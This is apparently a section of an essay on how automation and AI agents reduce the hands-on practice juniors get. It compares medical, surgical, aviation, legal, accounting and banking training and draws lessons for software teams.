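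McKinsey cites an experiment in which first-year medical students spent five days answering AI-generated questions about cases and getting personalised feedback. They then did better on those diagnoses than second-year students, and they still remembered what they had learned two weeks later. The second-years hadn't recently practised the same diagnoses, so this doesn't mean the first-years were better doctors overall. Still, the result is encouraging for guided access, and software teams could easily copy the method. A junior could write down why they think an order of exactly £50 fails before opening the agent, then compare their explanation with the agent's.

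Some professions already make practice compulsory, usually by setting a minimum count. American general surgery residents must take part in at least 20 chest operations before they finish, including five in which the surgeon opens the chest, according to Guo and colleagues. This guarantees some experience of open surgery but doesn't show how much of each operation the resident did. Guo and colleagues describe a move towards requiring trainees to show they can perform particular steps.

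A similar rule requires airline pilots in the United States to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days. This keeps them in practice, but it doesn't set a minimum number of hours for flying by hand. In their reply, Budzyń and his co-authors cite aviation as a field in which too much automation has weakened manual skills. A minimum count therefore doesn't seem to be enough by itself to maintain those skills.

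A software firm that required one hand-written bug fix a week would have the same problem. A junior could meet the target by choosing trivial fixes or getting the answers from a senior. The firm would learn much more by checking every few months whether the junior can trace an unfamiliar fault alone, though this would be harder to arrange.

### Law, accounting and banking

Clients used to pay for routine reviews from which junior lawyers learned, as in Garicano's law-firm example. Beane writes that top firms are now automating document review, so they no longer need to involve junior lawyers or bill for their time. Clients pay less and the firms can handle more work with fewer staff, but the juniors see less of what senior lawyers do.

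Beane quotes a warning in the legal press that "a whole generation of lawyers" is missing out on training. The concern is plausible, but the warning is not a measurement of lost training. The three-month trial with patent lawyers doesn't settle the question, because it didn't test what happens when a firm stops giving document review to new graduates.

There is some evidence of deskilling in accounting from before the current wave of AI. Scientific American describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had relied on an automated system for more than ten years. When their employer removed the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. A decade of complete reliance may do damage that three months of occasional use doesn't. The study covers only one group of accountants, but it is a warning for any firm that expects its senior developers to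 remember how to work without agents after a decade of relying on them.

There is much less evidence on what accounting firms' new training achieves. Smith reports that KPMG has rebuilt its early-careers training along similar lines to her own proposal, which is to name the judgements that people in each job must be able to make unaided. She gives no details of the programme and no results, so her account doesn't show whether the change works.

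McKinsey reports that Bank of America is taking on nearly 4,000 summer interns and graduates in 2026, the same as the year before, and redesigning their roles around AI. The bank's head of talent says it needs to give juniors simulations of the experience they used to get from routine tasks. Surgical trainees also used simulators to make up for lost practice, but Beane recommends letting learners struggle with real work, where they have to recover from their own mistakes.

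In a March 2026 survey cited by McKinsey, nearly three times as many executives and senior talent leaders expected AI to increase their entry-level hiring that year as expected a decrease. Yet a third of employers said AI had already reduced the tasks from which juniors learn. Both could be true, because a firm can hire as many graduates as before and still give them less to learn from. None of these employers has published figures on what its juniors can do unaided after a year or two. McKinsey also sells advice on how to organise such work.

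### What carries over to software

The first big difference is who pays for training. American teaching hospitals receive public money, mainly through Medicare, to help train residents. Law firms could recover some of the cost from clients. A software firm usually pays for a junior's training itself, with no guarantee that the junior will stay. If trainees lost practice even in hospitals that are paid to train them, software firms have little reason to assume that their juniors will keep getting practice without a deliberate effort.

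Surgeons must also complete years of supervised training to be licensed, while nobody needs a licence to build an online shop. A licence sets a minimum that an individual employer can't drop to save money. But the minimum can lag behind the tools, as it did for residents who qualified to operate with a robot they had barely used. Software firms can change their requirements as soon as the work changes, but they can also choose to have none.

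A surgeon notices bleeding immediately, but an endoscopist who misses an adenoma may never find out. A silent fault in code is more like the missed adenoma. Endoscopists track detection rates over hundreds of patients, which can reveal a decline that no single examination would. Software development has no equivalent in general use, but a firm could build a rough one by planting known faults in practice code and recording how many its developers find with and without an agent.

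A large advantage of software is that juniors can make mistakes safely. A junior can work on a separate copy of the code, break it and start again, and a reviewer can stop a bad change before any customer sees it. Surgeons take over from trainees mainly because of the risk to the patient. A small bug rarely carries that kind of risk, so a software team that never lets its juniors struggle is usually doing so to save time.

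Code review is software's closest equivalent to a surgeon watching a resident operate, but it happens afterwards, so the reviewer doesn't see where the junior hesitated. They see only the finished change, which may be the agent's work. Reviewers can recover some of what they missed by asking for the junior's first guess and main prompts. They then have to resist fixing the code themselves, even though that is as easy as a surgeon tapping the screen to take control of the robot. Sending the change back with a question takes longer, but it lets the junior make the repair.
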